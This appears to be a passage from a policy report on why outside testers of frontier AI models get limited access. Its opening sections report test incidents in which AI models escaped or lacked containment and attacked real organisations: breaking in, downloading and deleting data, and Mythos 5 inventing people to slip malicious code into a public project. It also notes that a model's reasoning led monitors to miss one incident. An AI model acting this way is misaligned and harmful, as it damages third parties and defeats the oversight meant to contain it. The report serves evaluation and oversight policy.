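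| Claude models at Irregular | Anthropic, in a search of old records that began on 23 July | Up to about 7 months | Break-ins at several organisations; one model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | Unknown | Break-in at one website; no known effect beyond its own data |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at Irregular | Unclear; Meta disclosed it on 5 August | Unknown | Break-in at one unnamed organisation |
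| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at UK AISI | UK AISI's security team, on 28 July | Within 3 days | No real-world harm found |

OpenAI's internal test was the only one in which the models broke out of an environment that was supposed to keep them offline. The delay was longer than the nine days shown in the table, because agents had first reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at the time, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was.

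At Irregular, a configuration error let the models reach the internet without breaking out, even though they were told they had no access. In one scenario, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website. Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular's error gave Meta's model internet access.

Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 past test runs. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic told Irregular about them on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a related case.

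In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some runs with internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR's investigation therefore helped uncover the incident before METR had reported any findings.

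Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had treated real systems as part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still misbehaved in about 30% of cases, so testers can't rely on a better model to make up for a poorly isolated test environment.

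Irregular's account is harder to assess. It traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic described a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular never gave the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the publication that an outside reader could not disprove anything in Irregular's account.

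### The 19 actions at UK AISI

UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and counted 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations without permission, across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Sol's two actions involved real accounts and services outside the test network.

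UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them which uses were prohibited. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and acknowledged that it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring alerted staff to the incident, because it had no system for monitoring this test as it ran. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

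The developers heard about it more slowly. OpenAI reports that UK AISI informed it on 3 August, six days after the alert.

### What OpenAI promised to review

On 4 August, OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside tests in the following weeks. The review would cover how the company identifies riskier tests, agrees their scope and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also cover isolation, the handling of login details, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and how testers report incidents. OpenAI promised to bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other labs to work on shared practices.

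Two weeks later, OpenAI detailed changes to its research systems in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company now required stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code and had put more barriers between riskier work and the internet. Automated monitors had to cover all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of the most urgent kind of alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

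These rules don't set comparable terms for outside testers. Many of OpenAI's own projects were still on hold in mid-August because they did not yet meet the new standard, and the company gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to the new systems. OpenAI also responded to the failure of test containment by tightening control over access to model weights, which adds protection against theft.

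### New conditions from Anthropic, UK AISI and Irregular

Anthropic has published the most specific conditions. On 31 August it announced that it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- **Isolation:** The test runs in a sealed environment with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model itself, and the tester checks this before every evaluation.
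- **Escape test:** The model under test first looks for weaknesses in the environment and tries to get out, under close human supervision.
- **Solvable tasks:** The tester confirms that each challenge has a solution.
- **Clear limits:** The instructions name the permitted targets and actions, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that there is no connection.
- **Live monitoring:** An automated monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond the agreed scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

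Testers can still ask for internet access, and Anthropic then works with them to check whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that oversteps. By 9 September the company was describing the practices as requirements. The requirements apply in full to outside testers who use their own environments or software for cyber tests, and Anthropic follows them too.

The UK AI Security Institute set itself similar rules. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. In August it was also building finer network controls and live monitoring, adding checks that tasks are solvable, and auditing past tests for similar behaviour. On 1 October it published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained.

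Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to recheck the names of fictional targets before each run and to publish a white paper on good practice. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company gave few details of the fixes it had already made.

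### Whether testers now get less

Some outside testing stopped for a time. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July and had resumed the outside ones by 31 August, less than six weeks later. Irregular suspended the tests involved in OpenAI's case. UK AISI stopped all related tests, and the legal news service Out-Law reports that it disabled access to the tested models for all its users that day. Irregular and UK AISI made these decisions themselves as testers, so not all of the interruptions came from developers shutting outsiders out.

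None of the published accounts from August to December 2026 describes a developer refusing a request for lowered safeguards or internet access because of the incidents. UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, but the White House's request explains this better than the incidents do. But testers who depend on developers' goodwill might not report a refusal.

At least one outside tester still had access to a model with lowered safeguards. In December, four months after reporting its own incident, UK AISI published its results from testing GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards disabled.

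The clearest loss is open internet access. Anthropic's testers could previously connect a test to the internet if their own set-up allowed it, but now they need the company's agreement. They can load common tools into a sealed environment in advance, but they can't predict everything a capable model would look for online, so some results may understate what an attacker could do with the same model.

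Simulations can replace part of what testers lose. UK AISI's September study of GPT-6 Astra looked for the same kind of attack on software projects that Mythos 5 had attempted, but without real targets. Anthropic cautions that its simulated results may not carry over to the real world. In those simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

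Meanwhile, investigators gained access. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks to examine the incidents at Irregular, with the option of an extension. METR could read records from before and after the incidents, and staff had permission to share confidential information. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. This access helps investigators explain what went wrong, but it doesn't replace tests of the next model.

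Political pressure could still lead to tighter limits. In its letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office questioned how Meta authorises reduced safeguards during tests. If developers respond by approving reduced safeguards less often, testers will find it harder to measure what a model can do without its filters.

### What the conditions could cost a small evaluator

Lost time may be the greatest drawback. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. Anthropic's conditions require the model under test to try to escape before the real work begins, so a tester can't finish this check before receiving the model. If the check took a day, it would use up a third to half of that time.

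Live monitoring also requires staff outside office hours. The runs in which Claude attacked real systems each took 10 to 34 hours of active work. A three-person organisation would need someone available overnight to respond to an alert, or have to split long tests into shorter ones and learn less about a model's persistence.

The monitors also need computing power. OpenAI says its own system uses roughly 20% as much as the models it watches. At that rate, a test that used $50,000 worth of computing would need another $10,000 for monitoring. A small tester might pay more or less than that, because it could use a simpler monitor but would have fewer tests over which to spread the cost of building it.

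Ordinary security software is a poor substitute for a purpose-built monitor, because it would flag the simulated attacks that the model is supposed to carry out. Purpose-built monitors can also fail. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

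These costs add to those testers already face. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July that testers often share a single connection with strict usage limits. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told the outlet that a harder cyber benchmark would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. One AI company had suggested letting its model search for flaws on the open internet instead. Anthropic's conditions would rule that out by default, leaving a small tester to buy the information.

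Free software can reduce some of the expense. UK AISI open-sourced parts of its testing system in June 2026 and has since released a tool for following an agent's work. A developer could also provide a ready-made, sealed environment. That would save a small evaluator weeks of preparation, but the developer might be able to see the test questions and would control part of the experiment.

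## Sorting the limits by reason

Since 2023, developers and governments have limited outside testing in many ways and for many stated reasons. Sorting the documented limits by reason shows roughly how often protection against theft was responsible, and how much that estimate depends on doubtful cases.

### How the sorting works

Each entry is one documented limit, meaning something specific that outsiders could not do, receive or publish on a known occasion or under a known rule. A five-day testing window and a contract clause are each one limit. A general complaint about poor access doesn't count, because it isn't tied to a single decision whose cause anyone could check.

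Every limit gets one main reason. Four of the reasons are the different meanings of security: theft protection, misuse prevention, test containment and national security restriction. Commercial confidentiality covers attempts to control what competitors and the public learn from information that a developer willingly shared with a tester. Schedule means the release date left no more time, and capacity means the developer or the tester lacked staff, equipment or skill. Everything else goes under "no reason given".

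The evidence for each reason also gets a grade. A reason is stated if it comes from the party that imposed the limit, reported if it comes from journalists, testers or others who know about the decision, and inferred if only the circumstances point to it.

When several reasons for a limit are plausible, the main one is whichever best explains that particular limit. For example, Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users because its safeguards are more permissive than those of Fable 5.1. That explains why the public can't use the model, but not why UK AISI, which had tested Mythos 5, could not test the next version before release. The White House's request is a better explanation for that limit.

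| Limit | Main reason | Evidence | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs refused UK officials their model weights, 2023 | Theft protection | Reported | Commercial confidentiality |
| OpenAI and Google restricted token probabilities, 2024 | Theft protection | Reported | None |
| METR had five business days with o1-preview, September 2024 | No reason given | None | Schedule |
| METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Schedule | Inferred | Capacity |
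| METR had two to three weeks with o3, April 2025 | Schedule | Reported | Capacity |
| OpenAI did the gpt-oss fine-tuning itself, 2025 | Capacity | Stated | Commercial confidentiality |
| UK AISI had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Schedule | Inferred | Capacity |
| OpenAI's contracts require approval before publication, as of November 2025 | Commercial confidentiality | Stated | Theft protection |
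| OpenAI gives testers production-ready models by default, as of November 2025 | No reason given | None | Theft protection |
| UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo at most eight, early 2026 | Schedule | Inferred | Capacity |
| Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, April 2026 | Misuse prevention | Stated | Publicity |
| Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, June 2026 | National security restriction | Reported | Rivalry between agencies |
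| The US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | National security restriction | Stated | Theft protection |
| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, June 2026 | National security restriction | Reported | Misuse prevention |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed or tightened the conditions for outside cyber tests, August 2026 | Test containment | Stated | None |
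| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, September 2026 | National security restriction | Reported | Test containment |

The testing windows were the hardest to classify. Most of their dates come from miclchen, whose list gives almost no causes. The Financial Times attributed short tests at OpenAI to release pressure in April 2025, the month o3 came out. Applying that explanation to GPT-4.5, released two months earlier, is an inference, and extending it to o1-preview, released in September 2024, would be a guess. Anthropic's remarks about short notice for Sonnet 4.5 and time pressure on Opus 4.6 describe a rushed schedule, but they don't establish that the rush caused the short windows.

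OpenAI's default is ambiguous for a different reason. OpenAI requires strict security measures when it makes exceptions, but it doesn't explain why the default exists.

### How the counts change

The table below compares the original count with two others. One moves three doubtful cases to the theft protection category, and the other keeps only reasons that someone stated or reported.

| Main reason | Original count | Doubtful cases moved to theft protection | Inferred reasons removed |
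|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| National security restriction | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Theft protection | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| No reason given | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Commercial confidentiality | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Misuse prevention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test containment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capacity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Theft protection was the main reason for two of the 16 limits, and both came before Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and OpenAI's reported clampdown in 2025. One was the labs' refusal to hand over weights, which affected government testers. The other was the change to token probabilities, which affected every customer, including researchers with ordinary accounts.

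The three doubtful cases are OpenAI's publication clauses, its default of sharing production-ready models, and the June suspension. The clauses protect trade secrets as well as ordinary business information. Fear of theft could also explain the default. The suspension was a government order, but one of its aims was to keep a powerful technology from foreign intelligence services. Counting all three as theft protection brings that category to five cases, or almost a third of the total.

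The evidence that schedules caused short windows is weaker than the original count suggests. Three of the four cases rest on inference, and without them "no reason given" becomes the largest group. If only stated reasons count, five limits remain: the publication clauses, gpt-oss, Mythos Preview, the June suspension and the new conditions for cyber tests. Each has a different reason, and none is protection against theft.

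The choice of cases matters too. There is no complete list of limits from which to draw a random sample, so the counts are not estimates of how common each reason is. Four other documented limits could have been in the table:

- Anthropic's redactions to METR's autumn 2026 assessment
- OpenAI's cap on excerpts from its agents' reasoning
- the encrypted prototype that investigators could not run
- Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving UK AISI access first

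Adding them would bring commercial confidentiality to three cases out of 20 and "no reason given" to four. Theft protection would stay at two, or rise to three if OpenAI locked the prototype to prevent theft.

The number of national security cases could also be too low. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interprets the White House's request as covering Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI and Anthropic released on 22 September. If UK AISI did not get any of the three before release, counting each model separately would add three cases.

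### Whether access fell after each security step

If theft protection has been keeping outside testers out, their access should have fallen after the labs tightened security. The table lists the main security steps and their dates, with the closest available comparisons of access.

| Security step | Outside access around that time | Fall in access? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Too few earlier tests to compare | Unclear |
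| Anthropic's ASL-3 controls, May 2025 | METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a week; UK AISI and CAISI later had about a week or less per model | Little change, but the testers differ |
| OpenAI's compartments, reported July 2025 | METR had two to three weeks with o3, three with GPT-5, and nine business days with a smaller update | No clear fall |
| Anthropic's hardening, April to early summer 2026 | UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards but missed Mythos 5.1; METR received internal data over 11 weeks | One fall, with another reported cause |
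| OpenAI's controls for Astra, August 2026 | UK AISI, Apollo and SecureBio tested Astra | None documented |
| Anthropic's isolated prototypes, October 2026 | UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2; METR had employee-like access | None documented |
| Anthropic's training delay, announced November 2026 | No later model to compare | Too early |

Government access also widened in the spring of 2026, while Anthropic was tightening its security. In May, the number of developers with CAISI agreements rose from two to five. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson said the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms.

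Testers' own accounts are less reassuring. In July 2026, some told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Tighter security may have contributed, since Anthropic had hardened its security shortly before, in the spring. However, Axios named neither the testers nor the developers, and it attributed the shorter testing time to the pace of development and the rising cost of computing. The complaint is still a good reason not to rely on published testing windows alone, since testers who lost time may never have published their dates.

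The clearest drop in outside scrutiny after a dated security measure came in March 2024, when OpenAI stopped its customers from tracking the probabilities of particular tokens. That measure limited research directly. The steps of 2025 and 2026 mostly changed how the labs handled their own staff, networks and weights, so any effect on outside testers would have been indirect. It might also take longer to appear than the few months between some of these steps and the next test.

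### Whether labs with stronger security give less access

The labs don't disclose their security levels, so this comparison relies on the measures they describe. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the most extensive measures. Their outside testing is also the best documented, though we would expect them to be among the most closed developers if stronger security led to less access. OpenAI gave several organisations helpful-only versions of its models and raw reasoning, and Anthropic gave METR months of internal data.

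Developers that claim less about their security show no clear pattern in outside testing. In August 2025 xAI claimed protection only against attackers without state backing. It also reported giving an unnamed tester more than five weeks with Grok 4. In the same survey, Meta mentioned no outside tests of Llama 4. Hurel and colleagues cite earlier research that found large differences between companies, some of which gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

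This is weak evidence that security makes companies more open. The comparison covers only four developers, and a company that publishes a lot about its security may simply publish more about its outside tests too. Anthropic and OpenAI also have large safety teams and close ties to testers, either of which could explain the access they give.

The labs' security may also differ too little for the comparison to show much. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, said in October 2026 that the AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). If Irving is right, no lab has yet reached the top levels of RAND's scale, and access under the present measures is a poor guide to what access would be like if a lab moved its best models onto fully isolated networks.

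### Whether theft protection could explain the limit

Some limits probably weren't set to prevent theft, because they do so little to prevent it. The five testing windows are the main example. A tester given another week would use the same login and secure connection, and the weights would stay on the developer's servers.

Charnock and colleagues treat length and depth of access as separate questions. They associate theft mainly with deeper access to a model, and think black-box access before release is compatible with strong security. They don't list theft among the drawbacks of longer tests.

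Another week still carries some risk. Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of each type of access as low, medium or high. The table shows some of their ratings for three types.

| Type of access | Stealing the model | Getting round its safeguards | Access that outlasts its permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | Not rated |
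| Changing its internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | High | High |

A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access, and a medium rating means the access helps but is not the main route. Querying gets a medium rating for theft because someone could collect enough answers to train a copy. The researchers also warn that long-term access lets a person extract information gradually, so a longer period of access adds some risk.

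But a short testing window is a poor defence against model theft. A tester with a fixed daily allowance can collect four times as many answers in 20 days as in five, but the developer could offset this by cutting the allowance to a quarter. Some attacks also need very little time or money, as Carlini and colleagues showed with two older OpenAI models. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing query patterns, making logins expire automatically and banning testers from collecting answers to train a copy, all of which protect against theft without shortening the test.

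Customers can also query a model as soon as it comes out, so a thief who only needs ordinary answers would gain little from having them a week early. A developer has a better security reason to limit how long testers can use raw reasoning and helpful-only versions, because customers never get them.

Theft is an even less plausible reason in the case of gpt-oss, because OpenAI was about to publish the weights. CAISI's public reports contained test results, not a model that anyone could steal. UK AISI had already tested Mythos 5, so withholding the next version would have done little to reduce the general risk of sharing such models with the institute.

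Theft protection is a more plausible reason for OpenAI's publication clauses, mainly where the clauses cover technical details. Hurel and colleagues give evaluation data no rating for model theft, but they rate it a medium risk for helping someone work out how to build a similar model and a high risk for accidental leaks.

The theft explanation therefore best fits the five cases in the more generous count: the weights, the token probabilities, the publication clauses, OpenAI's default and, more loosely, the June suspension. It fits the other 11 poorly.

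### The contrary evidence from the RUSI taskforce

The best evidence that security limits outside testing comes from a RUSI taskforce on secure access. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues published the taskforce's report, which describes developers restricting access "out of security concerns".

The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025. It heard from 39 experts, either in the workshops or in individual consultations. They included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, policy experts and people from frontier labs. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts of the report in early 2026.

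This evidence deserves weight because some of these people take part in negotiations that outsiders never see. Lab staff may know why their company turned down a request, and evaluators know what they asked for and didn't get. If security had played no real part in these decisions, someone in the group could have objected to the claim that it did.

However, the report's main text is more tentative about this than its summary. Hurel and colleagues write there that perceived security risks "may play a significant role" in holding back outside evaluation. They also link developers' caution to a greater sensitivity to risk, but they don't give an example of a developer refusing a request because of security.

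They also use "security" broadly, to cover risks that include theft of the model and of the knowledge needed to rebuild it, attempts to bypass safeguards, and the use of models for attacks. A developer that withholds a helpful-only version to stop cyberattacks is preventing misuse, but would still fit the description of a company acting out of security concerns.

The taskforce was also likely to hear more about security than about other causes. Its workshops covered the risks of outside evaluation, the risks of each type of access, and ways to reduce them. None was about release schedules, staff shortages or commercial motives. Google supported the project, and a developer may prefer that people attribute its caution to security rather than competition, but there is no sign that Google shaped the report.

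The report also doesn't show that testers often cause security failures. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples don't necessarily involve outside evaluations. In one example, attackers stole login tokens from a sales chatbot. A developer can reasonably prepare for a threat before it materialises, but it is then harder to judge how much of the caution is necessary.

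The taskforce's findings are good evidence that labs and testers see security as a real obstacle. They don't show how many limits security caused or how much of the concern was about theft. They also cover only private evaluators and independent researchers, so they aren't evidence about the limits on UK AISI and CAISI.

### Commercial reasons and the need for goodwill

Eight months before the taskforce's report, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) listed reasons why companies don't give outside assessors the information they need. Companies may want to protect commercial secrets, may put product delivery first, or may not realise how risky their systems are. They may also fear that sharing too much could make their systems less secure, because they don't know exactly what assessors need.

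Security is one of the four causes listed, and the government links it to confusion about what to share. If that is right, clearer requirements would remove part of the problem without any change in security. The government plans to have a consortium work out what information each kind of assessment requires.

The roadmap draws on an economic analysis, expert roundtables and commissioned research. It covers a British industry of more than 524 companies that check AI systems of every kind, so its list may not fit a handful of frontier labs. A bank may not understand the risks of its chatbot, but Anthropic and OpenAI employ large teams to study such risks. Frontier labs also have more valuable secrets than the average company, so fear of theft may matter more to them.

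Hurel and colleagues cite the roadmap to support their account of access problems. Their summary lists commercial secrets, security and poor record-keeping but omits companies' focus on delivering products, even though release pressure is the most common explanation for the short testing windows.

The roadmap also mentions secure enclaves, which UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted for AI evaluation. If enclaves became practical for large models and developers still refused deep access, fear of theft would be a much less convincing explanation.

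Testers attribute some limits to their dependence on the companies' goodwill, a reason that none of the eight categories covers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Chan attributed short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks to this dependence.

A tight schedule may explain why a developer offers only five days of testing, but the tester accepts five days because it can't demand more. Testers accept limits that developers attribute to security for the same reason. If a law guaranteed testers 20 business days, a developer with the same security concerns and planned release date would have to start the test earlier or delay the launch.

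### When a stated reason may not be the real one

A stated reason for a limit is usually better evidence than silence, but companies and governments can choose the explanation that makes them look best. Security sounds responsible, and outsiders often can't check the claim without seeing the protected information.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability, illustrates the difficulty. The law firm CMS acknowledges in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that sceptics regard warnings like Anthropic's as publicity stunts, but it considers it naïve to dismiss this one, partly because of UK AISI's test results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the release with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, an early text generator, over fears of disinformation and spam. Safety and publicity could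 both have been motives, since a sincere warning can also attract customers.

The government's reasons are just as hard to judge. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, citing security concerns. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites a source who told CNN that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. That supports the official explanation, because the administration had restricted another model of similar ability two weeks earlier.

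Later reports make it less clear who was setting the limits. According to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes now require government approval. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. If those sources are right, some limits that look like a developer's own precautions against misuse are partly national security restrictions.

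Three questions can help test a stated reason for a limit: Did others who posed the same risk get access? Did the limit end when its supposed cause did? Would a milder measure have been enough? The withholding of Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI is a useful example because it has several competing explanations.

Anthropic did not at first explain why it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company had not linked the decision to the institute's findings about Mythos 5, which had acted against real people during the institute's tests. The Financial Times reported that comparable US organisations did have access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. METR also tested the model before release. If Anthropic had acted out of a general fear of theft or poorly contained tests,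 it would probably have limited access for some of these organisations too.

Other European bodies also had to wait. TNW reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, but did not have access to Mythos 5.1. The delay fits a policy of giving American organisations priority, but slow negotiations could also explain it.

The limit ended soon after its reported cause did. According to The Straits Times, the October reversal allowed developers to share models with UK AISI without coming into conflict with the administration, but it did not require them to. UK AISI's results appeared in the system card for Mythos 5.2 in November, which suggests that Anthropic was willing to resume testing once the government allowed it.

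National security restriction is the best-supported explanation, although the dates don't fit perfectly because the White House's request became public about three weeks after the model's release.

The US government's aim is less clear. An administration official cited both the security of American systems and the companies' nationality. According to TNW, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On his view, the policy was meant to preserve that lead as well as to protect computer systems, and the term "national security" covers both aims.

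OpenAI's publication clauses give it a general right to refuse publication, and the stated reason is to protect confidential information. Specific redactions, a milder measure that OpenAI accepted for METR's Frontier Risk Report, would also protect that information, so the general right is broader than the stated reason requires.

### What the table leaves out

The table includes only limits that someone made public. A tester who expects a refusal may never ask, which leaves no decision to record. Small organisations are especially likely to be missing, because they may not have the contacts to request access or the security to qualify for it.

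Many refusals also stay private. The terms of OpenAI's contracts can themselves be confidential, and METR discourages its staff from confirming what the organisation lacks access to. Testers who hope to work with a developer again have another reason to keep quiet. Companies are more likely to announce a limit when they have a respectable reason for it, such as preventing misuse, than when they are short of staff or worried about a bad result.

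These gaps probably affect the count for theft protection more than the count for schedules. System cards often include test dates, which reveal a short testing window even if nobody explains it, but a refusal to let someone study a model's activations usually leaves no public trace. Hurel and colleagues rate reading a model's internals as the type of access with the highest risk of theft, and outsiders rarely get it for closed models. Yet apart from the UK's request for weights in 2023, the table contains no refusal of access that deep. The count of two cases out of 16 could therefore be too low, especially for research on how closed models work.

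Labs that cite security when their real reasons are commercial would cause the opposite error. A lab that feared a critical report or wanted to save staff time could cite the risk of theft, and the tester would have no way to check. The low count suggests that labs rarely do this in public, but they may do it more often in private negotiations.

In 2024, British MPs asked for a public account of refusals. Developers and testers could keep a fuller one that lists what testers requested, what they received and why the developer refused the rest. Outsiders could then compare the reasons across companies and see whether refusals became more common after a security change.
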